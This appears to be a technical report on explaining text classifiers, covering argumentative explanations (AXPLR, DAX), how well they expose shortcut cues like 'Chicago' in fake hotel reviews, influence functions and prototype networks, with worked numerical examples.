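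### How large the graphs are and how many arguments suffice

The table gives averages over the test texts, excluding the default argument. The two columns on direct arguments show the total number of links minus the links between patterns, which is the maximum length of a shallow list for an average text.

| Dataset | Matched patterns | Links between patterns | Direct arguments, top-down | Direct arguments, bottom-up |
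|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 9.1 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Amazon clothes | 15.1 | 12.7 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | 18.4 | 8.2 | 13.8 | 13.3 |

For a clothes review, a top-down shallow explanation can show at most about 5 of the 15 matched patterns. The other 10 affect the strengths but are hidden unless the reader opens the items.

The hotel graphs are much flatter. Of about 18 matched patterns, nearly 14 are most general and over 13 are most specific, so at least 8 or 9 must be both. Such patterns have no links to other patterns, and AXPLR gives them the same score as FLX does. The argumentative structure can therefore change the hotel explanations less than the clothes explanations.

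To decide how many items to show, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni measured sufficiency. They took the default argument's base score after flipping, subtracted the strengths of all its attackers, and counted how many supporters were needed to bring the total above 0. In the top-down graph for the sausage sentence, "better" alone is not enough, since −0.1 − 0.85 + 0.75 = −0.2. Adding "hot sausages" brings the total to 0.3, so the prediction needs two supporters. In the bottom-up graph, "hot sausages" is enough by itself.

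Roughly one to three supporters were enough for 80 per cent of the clothes reviews, and three or four for 80 per cent of the hotel reviews. Messages classified as spam needed four to six. Messages classified as "not spam" often needed none, because the bias alone outweighed the attackers. For the spam and clothes datasets, bottom-up graphs needed more supporters than top-down ones, probably because the bottom-up graphs spread the strength over more direct arguments. One supporter was usually enough for an argument lower in the graph.

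These counts offer some guidance on the length of a list, but "sufficient" here means only that the patterns' strengths, taken as given, add up to a positive number. The calculation doesn't test what the model would predict for a text that contained only those patterns.

### The division that the model does not contain

The default argument's strength is exact, but the strengths of the other arguments depend on the rule that each one divides its strength equally. Any other division whose parts add up to the whole would also preserve the prediction. In the top-down graph, AXPLR subtracts half of the 0.9 for "nothing better" from "better" and adds the other half to "nothing". If it subtracted all 0.9 from "better", the strength of "better" would be 0.3, and "hot sausages" would become the strongest evidence for "positive". If it added all 0.9 to "nothing", "better" would stay at 1.2.

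The −0.9 weight belongs to the combination of "nothing" and "better", and the model provides no basis for dividing it between the two words. Replacing either word with a neutral one removes the entire weight, because the pattern needs both.

Dividing equally has some justification. The Shapley value, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint result among contributors, would also halve the −0.9 if the two words were the contributors, giving the same 0.85 and 0.75. SHAP, a popular method for scoring input features, builds on this rule. But the match depends on the model having one general pattern for each word. If GrASP had not kept "nothing" as a pattern, AXPLR would take the full 0.9 from "better", whereas the Shapley value would still split it between the two words.

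The bottom-up arrangement gave the better answer for the sausage sentence partly because no argument there had to divide its strength. "Nothing" and "better" each bore on one argument, so the 0.1 for "nothing better" was simply the sum of three weights. Adding one almost irrelevant pattern changes this. Suppose that the model also had a pattern for a positive word followed by "than", with a weight of 0.01, and that all its other weights stayed the same. The new pattern matches "better than", so "better" now bears on two arguments and gives 0.6 to each:

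"nothing better": 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.7

"better than": 0.01 + 0.6 = 0.61

The logit rises from 0.3 to 0.31, and the model behaves almost exactly as before. But in the explanation, "nothing better" rises from 0.1 to 0.7, and "better than" becomes the strongest evidence for "positive", ahead of "hot sausages" at 0.5.

This kind of division is common in real graphs. The published averages imply that in the bottom-up graphs, a pattern with a more specific relative affects about two such relatives for clothes reviews and nearly three for correctly detected spam. In the top-down graphs, a pattern with a more general relative affects about 1.2 such relatives for clothes reviews and 1.5 for correctly detected spam. For these two datasets, the bottom-up arrangement, which repaired the sausage example, therefore relies more on the convention.

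When comparing AXPLR with related methods, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni acknowledge that the strength of an individual argument does not exist in the PLR model and that their formula approximates it by assuming an equal distribution. They call the method "complete but intentionally approximate" because each matched pattern has its own argument, as does the bias, and the approximation is meant to give plausible explanations. Their conclusion nevertheless describes the graphs as faithful to the model. The base scores and the total are faithful, but the order of the items in an explanation depends partly on the equal-distribution assumption.

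Another approach leaves the weights unchanged. *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* (Berman, 2024) draws arguments from a logistic regression model that predicts whether a person is introverted from their taste in music. A chatbot makes a claim, such as "I think this person is introverted", and supports it with a fact about the person, such as a liking for high-energy music. If the user doesn't see the connection, the chatbot adds a general rule, which Berman calls a warrant, that people who like such music are more likely to be introverted. An argument's strength is the size of the feature's contribution to the model's sum, with no sharing between features.

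These numbers are all in the model, but applied to PLR they would be the FLX scores, and "better" would again score 1.2. Berman sets aside features that combine several variables, as many GrASP patterns do. The warrants could still help expose shortcuts. "Texts that mention hot sausages are more likely to be positive" is the rule behind the weight, and a reader can judge whether it is reasonable. Berman suggests this benefit but knew of no experiment showing that such arguments help people work with a model.

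### Arguments from neural networks

*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) presents DAX, a framework that treats neurons or groups of neurons as arguments, since a neural text classifier has no list of readable patterns to use. DAX builds an explanation in three steps.

The designer first chooses which parts of the network to include and records which parts can influence which others. For text, Albini and colleagues used a convolutional network, whose detectors respond to short stretches of words. They included the input, the neurons that hold each detector's strongest response, and the output neuron for the predicted class. This gives the explanation a middle layer, whereas most methods connect the input words directly to the output.

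The second step turns influences into supports and attacks. In a simple version, one neuron supports another if its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection is positive, and attacks it if the product is negative. The designer derives the strengths of these supports and attacks from the network, for example with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction backwards through the network and assigns each neuron a share of it. The last step presents the arguments in a form that people can understand, such as a conversation.

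DAX avoids AXPLR's equal division by giving a neuron that influences several others a separate argument for each influence. The graph is then a tree, so no argument has to split its strength. But relevance propagation uses its own rules to divide up a prediction, so the method still depends on a convention. The middle arguments are also harder to interpret than PLR patterns, which specify exactly which texts they match. A neuron needs some further representation, and the quality of that representation limits the quality of the explanation.

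Albini and colleagues report that people trusted DAX more than SHAP and LIME (another method that scores input features), and found it easier to understand and more insightful. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about faithfulness implies that such results show that users accept an explanation, but not whether it reflects what the network did.

The more recent *Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) makes the argument graph part of the classifier. Its arguments are labelled training cases, which support cases with the same label and attack cases with a different one. Neural networks set the base scores and the weights of the links. An argument's strength is its base score plus the weighted strengths of the arguments that support or attack it, with negative totals set to 0. The formula resembles AXPLR's, except that learned weights replace the equal shares.

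Because the prediction comes from this calculation, the strengths in the graph exist in the model. But the networks that produce the base scores and link weights are still opaque, so the graph can show that one case attacks another but not which feature of the two cases is responsible. Gould and Toni tested the method on tables of data and on images, where it performed about as well as standard neural networks, but they did not test it on text.

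## Does arranging patterns as arguments bring a shortcut forward or bury it?

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni expected AXPLR to help people debug a classifier better than the flat explanation (FLX) would, because a pattern's weight can mislead people when related patterns alter its effect. They did not test this on shortcuts. Anyone can do so by hand for PLR, because a word's removal effect is the sum of the weights of all the patterns that stop matching when a neutral word replaces it. An explanation discloses a shortcut well if it scores the shortcut word close to that sum and ranks it near the top.

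The calculations below are original to this report. They apply the published strength formula to one example from Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni and to two examples with invented weights, so they show what the method can expose or hide, but not how often it does either. All removal effects are changes in the logit.

### Case one: a dish that counts as praise

In the sausage sentence, the dubious cue is "hot sausages". Removing it has an effect of 0.5, which is enough to flip the prediction, while removing "better" has an effect of 0.3. FLX and the top-down arrangement still list "better" first among the evidence for "positive", so a reader who reads only the first item sees nothing odd. The bottom-up arrangement lists "hot sausages" first.

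The same bottom-up list hides a different fault, which is that the classifier counts "nothing" as negative even though "nothing better than" is praise. Removing "nothing" takes away two negative weights, −0.4 and −0.9, and raises the logit from 0.3 to 1.6, a larger effect than any other word in the sentence has. The bottom-up list includes the word only in "nothing better", scored at 0.1 as weak evidence for "negative". The top-down list gives "nothing" 0.85, the highest score in that list.

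### Case two: one word in several patterns

The cue in the second case comes from the hotel reviews, which are all about hotels in Chicago. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained logistic regression models on the individual words of these reviews. "Chicago" was one of 14 words that pointed to a fake review in all ten training runs. They suggest that writers of fake reviews like to give a hotel's full name, including the city. If so, naming places is a real sign of a fake review, but the word "Chicago" is a poor stand-in for it, because someone inventing a stay in Houston would write "Houston".

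A sample review in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) mentions Chicago four times, with "in", "to" and "visit" before the name and "Skyline" after it. Suppose that a PLR model gives "Chicago" a weight of 0.9 towards "deceptive", and gives "in Chicago", "to Chicago" and "visit Chicago" 0.1 each. It also gives 0.5 to an unrelated pattern for exaggerated praise, which is a legitimate sign of deception. If a review matches all five patterns and the bias is −0.7, close to that of the trained hotel model, the logit is 1.0 and the prediction is "deceptive".

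Replacing every "Chicago" with a neutral word removes four patterns, which lowers the logit from 1.0 to −0.2 and flips the prediction. Removing the exaggerated praise instead lowers the logit to 0.5, so the prediction doesn't change.

The top-down arrangement gets this right. The three specific patterns pass their whole strength to "Chicago", which then scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, equal to the removal effect. FLX also ranks the word first, at 0.9. In the bottom-up arrangement, "Chicago" divides its 0.9 among the three specific patterns, and each scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Exaggerated praise now ranks first at 0.5, above all three. The reader of a deep explanation could open any of the three and find "Chicago" underneath at 0.9, but the reader of a shallow one has to notice the repeated word and add up the scores.

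A shortcut is buried this way only if specific patterns match the same text, and a real review may not have them. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's deep explanation of one hotel review, "Chicago" is a separate item, third among the evidence for "deceptive", even though the graph is bottom-up. The risk of burial is probably greater for the clothes reviews and for spam, where patterns overlap more than in the hotel reviews.

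A small change to the weights makes the top-down arrangement the misleading one. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.1 to a pattern for any city name and 0.8 to "Chicago". The top-down list shows "any city name" at 0.9, which looks like the general habit that Qu and colleagues describe, while the bottom-up list shows "Chicago" at 0.9. Replacing "Chicago" with "Houston" would lower the logit by 0.8, so the model depends almost entirely on the one city, and the bottom-up list is the better guide. Neither arrangement is safer in general, because how well each reveals a shortcut depends on whether the patterns it shows are as general as the shortcut.

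### Case three: a neighbouring word that cancels the cue

Suppose "Chicago" has a weight of 0.6 and "in Chicago" a weight of −0.5. In a review that contains "in Chicago", replacing "Chicago" lowers the logit by only 0.1. Both AXPLR arrangements show 0.1 towards "deceptive", the top-down one for "Chicago" and the bottom-up one for "in Chicago", so both are correct for this review. FLX shows 0.6 towards "deceptive" and 0.5 against it, which makes "Chicago" look more important to this prediction than it is.

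In a second review, which contains "visit Chicago" but never "in Chicago", the removal effect is 0.6, and all three explanations show this. An auditor who saw only the AXPLR explanation of the first review would reasonably dismiss the cue. FLX overstates the word's contribution in the first review, but it better indicates how the model will behave on the second.

### Adding up the scores by word

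Besides the list, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave people the review with words highlighted. A word's colour intensity was the sum of the scores of all the patterns it matched. For AXPLR, they counted only the patterns linked directly to the default argument, since the scores of these patterns already included the effect of the others. In case two, summing the scores fixes the bottom-up explanation, because "Chicago" belongs to all three entries and so gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

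The table compares these sums with the removal effects. A minus sign means that the word counts towards "negative".

| Example | Word | Removal effect | FLX sum | Top-down sum | Bottom-up sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | "nothing" | −1.3 | −1.3 | −0.85 | −0.1 |
| Case one | "better" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.1 |
| Case one | "sausages" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Case two | "Chicago" | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
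| Case three, with "in Chicago" | "Chicago" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The FLX sums are necessarily right in every row. Adding the weights of all the patterns that use a word is the same calculation as its removal effect, provided that the sum covers every matched pattern, the edit covers every occurrence of the word, and the replacement matches nothing new. The bottom-up highlighting colours "better" as slightly negative, although the model treats it as positive. So the flat scores are enough to find out how much a PLR prediction depends on a word, and the argument graph adds only an account of which patterns modify which.

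AXPLR's scores can't match the removal effects in general, because the scores must add up to the patterns' total effect on the logit. In the sausage sentence, the patterns together raise the logit by 0.4, from the bias of −0.1 to 0.3. The strengths in either AXPLR list also add up to 0.4 when those against the prediction are counted as negative. The removal effects of "nothing", "better" and "hot sausages" add up to −0.5, because removing either "nothing" or "better" also removes the −0.9 for "nothing better", which is therefore counted twice. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) lists the adding-up requirement among several principles for judging such scores. The requirement is reasonable for an explanation that divides up a prediction, but an auditor asking what would happen without a certain word needs the removal effect.

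*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) examines several measures of how much one argument contributes to another. One of them, a version of the removal effect, is the change in the second argument's strength when the first is removed. In case two, removing only "Chicago" gives 1.2 in the top-down arrangement, where the three specific patterns lose their only route to the default argument, and 0.9 in the bottom-up arrangement, where they keep it. A gradient, which measures the effect of a small change in a base score, has the same size for every pattern in an AXPLR graph, so it can't rank them. Removing "Chicago" together with its three specific patterns gives 1.2 in both arrangements. Removing them together is the right choice for this purpose, because no edit to the text removes the general pattern and leaves the specific ones.

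### From one text to many

Even an exact removal effect describes only one text. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people who say a model relies on a spurious correlation are making a general claim about any input that contains the cue. In case three, if 70 of 100 reviews that mention Chicago contain "in Chicago" and the other 30 do not, someone who reads three random explanations has about a one in three chance of seeing only the harmless-looking 0.1.

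An auditor therefore has to combine explanations over many texts, and should do so word by word. Averaging AXPLR's strengths for each pattern doesn't work well, because a pattern's strength depends on which other patterns match the same text. With the weights of case two, the bottom-up strength of "in Chicago" is 1.0 if it is the only specific pattern in the review, 0.55 if there are two and 0.4 if there are three. The average would change with the mix of reviews even if the model stayed the same.

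A better procedure is to collect every text that contains the word, replace all its occurrences with a neutral filler, and match the patterns again. The auditor then records the change in the logit and whether the prediction flipped. For PLR this takes only pattern matching and addition, so it is feasible for every word in the collection. The auditor also needs to see the spread of the effects, because an average can hide differences between texts. In the example of 100 reviews, the average removal effect is 0.25, but the individual effects fall into two groups, at 0.1 and 0.6. Effects with opposite signs could average to zero. Sorting the words by the number of flipped predictions, and then by the largest effects, would catch both common cues and rare but powerful ones.

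*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) similarly merges the word scores of many single explanations into a global one. It names FIND, a debugging tool that turns the scores from all examples into word clouds, as its closest predecessor. Such summaries inherit any error in the scores. Submodular pick, the method Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used to choose ten reviews for a tutorial, has the same problem. It selects a few texts whose explanations together cover the important features. If it used the scores from the bottom-up list in case two, it would treat "Chicago" as three middling features.

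### Shortcuts spread over unrelated patterns

Adding up weights by word fails when the shortcut isn't a word. AXPLR does not link cues that merely occur together. A classifier might use ten features of a publisher's house style, each with a weight of 0.15, and one legitimate pattern with a weight of 0.5. If no style pattern contains another, FLX and both AXPLR arrangements give the same list, with the legitimate pattern first and the ten style features after it, even though the style features' weights add up to 1.5.

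Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, gives a real example from news classification. The study audited a popular collection in which the real articles come from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets. The agency's name appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones, so a list of top weights would almost certainly show it. But when Verma removed the name, along with topic labels and duplicate articles, the F1 score of a linear classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left it at 0.926. The remaining signal was editorial style, spread in small amounts across the vocabulary. This signal had little to do with truth, since the models ranked claims from an independent collection barely better than chance.

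Verma's classifiers used single words and short phrases rather than GrASP patterns, and had up to 50,000 features compared with PLR's 100 or 200, so a PLR model could not spread a shortcut over as many features. But the audit still shows that a reader can find and remove the most conspicuous shortcut and leave the problem almost unchanged. To catch this, an auditor would have to group patterns that tend to match the same training texts, whether or not one contains the other, and compute the effect of removing the whole group. Correlation alone doesn't make a group illegitimate, since legitimate signs of a class also occur together.

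### What an auditor should display

For a single text, the main display should list words by removal effect and show the bias separately. Below each word, it should show every pattern that uses the word, with its original weight, so that readers can still see a weight of 0.6 when another of −0.5 offsets it. The argument graph is useful at this second level because it shows that "in Chicago" modifies "Chicago".

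An explanation should list the evidence for both classes. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni show an explanation of a word-based classifier's correct prediction that a review was genuine, in which "Chicago" is the top evidence for "deceptive". A list of only the supporting evidence would have omitted this cue because it counted against the prediction.

The auditor needs to see each word's record over the whole collection beside the word. For "Chicago" in case three, the record would cover 100 reviews, with a removal effect of 0.1 in 70 of them and 0.6 in the other 30. It would also give the number of predictions that flip and a few reviews from each group, which should include genuine reviews that the model calls fake because of the word. Groups of patterns that often match together need their own entries. The software library for GrASP, the algorithm of Shnarch and colleagues, already provides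 part of this. Its reports list the texts of each class that a pattern matches, and clicking a word shows every pattern that matched it.

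## How are example-based explanations built?

Example-based explanations point to training texts, whereas a pattern's weight in PLR does not show which training texts produced it. How an explanation chooses those texts determines what a reader can conclude about the model. Despite its similar name, the "instance-based" method in *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2018) is a removal test. It deletes each word of a text in turn and records how the class probabilities change, without showing any training texts.

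### Phrases that a pattern matched

The simplest method finds phrases in the training data that match the same pattern as the text and shows a few of them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did this when they asked crowd workers whether a pattern was evidence for one class or the other. For each pattern they sampled five different phrases, or used all of them if there were fewer than five. One pattern from the clothes reviews appeared as "'m returning", "was return", "was returned" and "be returned".

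Five workers judged each item. On the clothes reviews, their agreement was 0.21 when they saw a description of the pattern and 0.30 when they saw the matched phrases, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advise showing matched phrases as well as the pattern.

The phrases show directly what a pattern matches. A reader puzzled by "a type of touch" in a hotel review would see from them that the pattern matches "reception". But the phrases don't show the pattern's weight, and sampling different phrases hides how common each one is. Suppose the pattern matched 100 phrases, 96 of them "reception" and the other four all different. The sample would give all five phrases equal prominence, although the pattern mostly detects one word. Printing the number of matches in each class beside each phrase would show how common each one is, as well as the correlation that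 the model learned from.

### The nearest training texts

Another method shows the whole training texts that are closest to the new text in the model's representation. PLR represents a text by the patterns it matches, so the nearest texts are those that share the most patterns with the new text, and the display can list the shared patterns beside each one. A neural model represents a text as a long list of numbers without readable names, so the reader sees the nearest texts but not why they are close.

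Even in PLR, which training text is "nearest" depends on the measure. Suppose that a review matches four patterns. A short training review also matches four, three of them shared, while a long one matches 20, including all four. The long review is nearer by number of shared patterns, four to three, so ranking by this count tends to fill the list with long texts. The short review is nearer if distance is the number of patterns that only one of the two texts matches (2 against 16). It is also nearer by cosine similarity (0.75 against 0.45), which divides the shared count by the square root of the product of the two totals.

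None of these measures uses the learned weights. A shared pattern with a weight of 0.01 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.9, so a text can be a close neighbour because of patterns that hardly affect the prediction.

A list of neighbours shows which texts the model represents as similar, but not that they caused the prediction or that the model classifies by comparing texts. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that labels a sentence using the nearest training sentences in the representation of BART, a neural language model. Its macro F1 in detecting propaganda was 0.67, against 0.75 for BART with an ordinary output layer. The two classifiers must disagree on many sentences, so neighbours can be a poor explanation of the ordinary model's predictions.

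### Influence and its formula

Influence functions estimate what would happen to a prediction if one training text were missing. Retraining the model without each text in turn would give the answer directly, but this is very slow for large models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut calculation from robust statistics. It first estimates how the model's parameters would change if a training text z had slightly more weight, then how that change would affect the loss on the text t whose prediction needs explaining:

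influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Removing z from n training texts amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n, so

change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For logistic regression the gradients are simple. With y as the label (1 or 0), p as the model's probability for label 1, and f as the list of pattern features, the gradient is −(y − p)f, as the derivation in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) shows. The two minus signs cancel:

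change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) (y_t − p_t)(y_z − p_z) f_tᵀ H⁻¹ f_z

Setting the curvature aside means replacing H with the identity matrix. Since each feature is 0 or 1, multiplying the two lists then simply counts the patterns that both texts match. Leaving out 1/n, which is the same for every training text, gives

simplified score = (y_t − p_t) × (y_z − p_z) × number of shared patterns

The score is the product of two prediction errors and a count. A full calculation adds 1 to the count because the bias acts as one more pattern that every text matches. The label y_t can be the one the model predicted, so that the score can explain both correct and incorrect predictions. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses the predicted label, so a positive score means that removing the training text should lower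 the model's confidence in its prediction.

### Three training reviews

For example, an invented hotel review matches "Chicago", "in Chicago", "to Chicago", "visit Chicago" and a pattern for exaggerated praise. Its logit of 1.0 gives a probability of 0.731 for "deceptive", so its error is 0.269. The table shows scores for three training reviews, which match only the patterns listed.

| Patterns in the training review | Label | Shared patterns | Probability of "deceptive" | Error | Simplified score |
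|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chicago", "in Chicago", "to Chicago", "visit Chicago" | deceptive | 4 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.41 |
| Exaggerated praise | deceptive | 1 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.15 |
| "Chicago", "in Chicago" | truthful | 2 | 0.574 | −0.574 | −0.31 |

The fake review that repeatedly mentions Chicago supports the prediction most. The genuine review that mentions the city counts against the prediction, but a plain list of neighbours would rank it second without showing this. The score also depends on the model's error on each training review. A fake training review that matched the same five patterns as the new one would score only 0.36, less than the review in the first row, because the model already fits it well.

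The simplified scores are a rough version of influence, but they also divide the patterns' total effect on the logit exactly among the training texts if training penalises the squares of the weights and reaches the minimum. In that case, each pattern's weight is exactly proportional to the sum of the errors on the training texts that match it. The logit without the bias is therefore proportional to the sum, over all training texts, of each text's error times the number of patterns it shares with the new text. An auditor could add up the scores of all the reviews that mention Chicago to see how much of the pull towards "deceptive" came from them.

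This division does not predict the effect of removing a text, because the model would then refit and its errors on all the other texts would change. The curvature term accounts for these changes.

### What the curvature term changes

Koh and Liang describe the curvature term as the "resistance" of the other training texts to the removal of one. Suppose 400 of 1,000 training reviews match "Chicago", 50 match exaggerated praise, and none match both. If the model is equally uncertain about all of them and the bias is ignored, sharing the praise pattern counts eight times as much as sharing "Chicago". Removing one of the 400 Chicago reviews hardly changes the weight on "Chicago", because the other 399 still support it. This is awkward for an auditor because a shortcut usually gets its weight from many texts, none of which matters much alone.

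Curvature can also cancel the effect of a shared pattern. A model with only two patterns, "Chicago" and "in Chicago", plus a bias and no penalty on the weights, can give a separate probability to each of three groups of reviews: those that don't mention Chicago, those with "in Chicago", and those that mention Chicago only in other ways. Removing a fake review with "in Chicago" changes the probability only for that group, so it has no influence on a review that says "visit Chicago", even though both reviews contain the pattern "Chicago" and the simplified score is positive.

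A training text can even count against a prediction of its own label. Suppose instead that the two patterns are "Chicago" and exaggerated praise, and that the four combinations of having or lacking them are equally common and equally uncertain. Removing a fake review that has only the praise lowers the weight of the praise. The model then raises the weight of the shortcut, "Chicago", to keep fitting the fake reviews that have both patterns. As a result, it rates a review that has only "Chicago" as more likely to be fake than before.

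The simplified score cannot show this, because it is never negative for a text with the predicted label. Koh and Liang found the same flaw when they studied a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. Pixel values, like pattern features, are never negative, so when the score left out curvature, every training image of a seven seemed to help the model recognise a given seven. Including curvature revealed that many of these images were harmful.

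When Koh and Liang retrained a logistic regression on ten digits, leaving out each of the 500 most influential images in turn, the actual changes in loss closely matched the estimates. The formula is less accurate for a text that largely determines its own prediction. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* corrects the estimate of a text's influence on its own loss by dividing it by 1 minus the text's leverage, which measures how much the fit depends on that text. At a leverage of 0.5, the plain formula gives only half the corrected value. For PLR with 100 or 200 patterns, a computer can invert H exactly, and even retraining without each text in turn is realistic for a few thousand short texts.

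### Influence in neural classifiers

The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has been trained until it reaches that minimum. But neural networks have irregular loss surfaces, and their training usually stops early. H is also far too large to invert directly. *TRAK* (2023) gets around this by starting from the estimate for logistic regression and adapting it to neural models.

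Han and colleagues applied the original formula to BERT, adding a "damping" term to make H invertible. They trained only the output layer and the last four of BERT's twelve transformer layers, on 10,000 examples. Even so, scoring all the training examples for one typical test input took about ten minutes on a graphics card.

To check the scores, they removed the tenth of the training set with the highest positive influence on a prediction, then retrained the model. On film reviews, its confidence fell by 6.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 when they removed a random tenth. On natural language inference, it fell by 11.6 points, while random removal left it almost unchanged. Removing the texts that most opposed the prediction raised confidence by only 0.2 points on film reviews and 2.0 on inference. The positive scores therefore identify texts that matter as a group, but the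 check does not show that the scores rank texts correctly within that group.

In one example, the model correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pair that most supported this prediction used the same sentence, "Because you're having fun", as both premise and hypothesis. Another supporting pair was "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". Neither pair shares a topic with the test sentences, and the reader has to notice that each hypothesis repeats words from its premise.

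More recent methods for language models differ mainly in how they treat curvature. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared GradSim, which ignores curvature, with TrackStar and K-FAC, which approximate it in different ways. It also scaled every gradient to the same length so that a few texts with very large gradients could not dominate. If we applied this scaling to PLR and ignored curvature, the simplified score would no longer depend on the size of the errors. It would be the cosine similarity of the matched patterns, with a minus sign if the labels differ. In PLR, this version of influence is therefore a nearest-neighbour search that also takes account of labels. The three training reviews would score 0.89, 0.45 and −0.63.

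Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type language models with and without the texts that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether the influence scores identified those texts. The top-scoring texts were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact. They also note that the effect of removing a single text varies with the randomness of retraining, and that removing texts one at a time can miss effects that come from a group of texts.

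### Prototype networks

The methods described so far add an explanation to a classifier that has already been trained. A prototype network instead changes the classifier itself, so that its predictions depend on the input's similarity to a small set of learned points. In *PROTOTEX*, Das and colleagues used such a network to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles.

Das and colleagues use an encoder, BART, to turn the sentence into a list of numbers. The network then computes the squared distance from this list to each of 20 prototypes, which are lists of the same length. To score each class, a linear layer multiplies each distance by a learned weight for that prototype and that class, then adds up the results. Das and colleagues set the bias of this layer to zero so that all the information has to pass through the prototypes.

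The training loss has three parts:

L = L_ce + λ₁L_p1 + λ₂L_p2

L_ce is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the other two terms. L_p1 is the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest training text. It keeps prototypes close to real texts that can represent them. L_p2 is the average squared distance from each training text to its nearest prototype, so it encourages the texts to cluster around the prototypes.

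Das and colleagues alternated between two kinds of update instead of minimising all the loss terms at once. In one, they moved only the prototypes, using L_p1 to bring them closer to training texts. In the other, they kept the prototypes fixed and adjusted the encoder and the linear layer, using L_ce and L_p2. Within each kind of update, they also alternated between sentences with and without propaganda, and ignored the other class's prototypes when calculating the clustering terms.

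They also normalised the distances. Without this step, many prototypes shared the same nearest training texts. The five nearest texts to each of the 20 prototypes included only 17 different texts out of a possible 100. With normalisation there were 88, so the prototypes could illustrate different things.

The collection has 21,230 sentences, of which 35.2 per cent contain propaganda. The simple version in the table lacks the alternating updates and the special prototype for sentences without propaganda, both described below.

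| Model | F1 on propaganda | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| ProtoTEx, simple version | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| ProtoTEx, distances not normalised | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoTEx, full version | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The full version matches BART, so the prototypes barely reduce accuracy on this task. The simple version differs in two ways, so its low score doesn't show which difference matters more.

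To explain a prediction, the display shows the training text nearest to each of the most influential prototypes. For a sentence about a scandal that set off a "feeding frenzy", the examples included one that called an investigation a "witch hunt". Das and colleagues highlighted these loaded phrases by hand for their paper; the network did not mark them.

They call these explanations faithful by design because the linear layer uses only the distances. The linear layer does work this way, but the display adds two approximations. It replaces each prototype with a real text that is only near it and may have features that the prototype lacks. It also ranks prototypes by closeness rather than by their contribution to the score. After normalisation, a close prototype with a distance of −1.5 and a weight of −0.2 adds 0.3 to a class score, while a more distant one at 1.0 with a weight of 0.8 adds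 0.8. The encoder also remains opaque. Because each distance is a single number, readers can't tell from it whether a sentence is close to a prototype because of its loaded language or because of the politician it names.

### Classes marked by absent cues

Propaganda has recognisable signs, and a sentence without propaganda is identified mainly by their absence. The same is true of spam and legitimate email. Word highlighting explains predictions of these negative classes poorly because it can only mark words that are in the text, while the predictions depend on words that are missing.

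Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used ten-word sentences to isolate the problem. In the first dataset, every sentence in one class contained "John" and every sentence in the other contained "James". In the second, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. They trained RoBERTa 200 times on each dataset with different random seeds and used layer-wise relevance propagation to score the words.

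When a name marked the class, models trained with different seeds gave almost identical explanations. For the class without a name, the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7. The scores were flatter, and the highest tended to be on words that did not determine the label, at the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

Das and colleagues handle absent cues by reserving one prototype for the negative class. Without it, the network can recognise a sentence without propaganda only by its distance from all the propaganda prototypes, and there is no suitable example to show. With it, ordinary sentences have their own cluster. But each prototype has a fixed nearest training text, so every sentence classified by the negative prototype gets the same main example. That example shows that the sentence was classified as ordinary,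 without showing which missing signs of propaganda the classification depended on.

The other constructions can do badly with PLR when a message matches no pattern and the spam model calls it "not spam" because of its bias. Such a message shares no patterns with any training text, so counting shared patterns cannot rank neighbours, and there are no matched phrases to show. If the bias counts as a shared pattern, the simplified influence score depends only on how badly the model fits each training message. The strongest opponents are then the spam messages that the model got most wrong, whatever they are about. A useful display would show the bias, list the patterns that most often lead to a spam prediction, and note that none of them matched.

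### Prototypes for sentences and phrases

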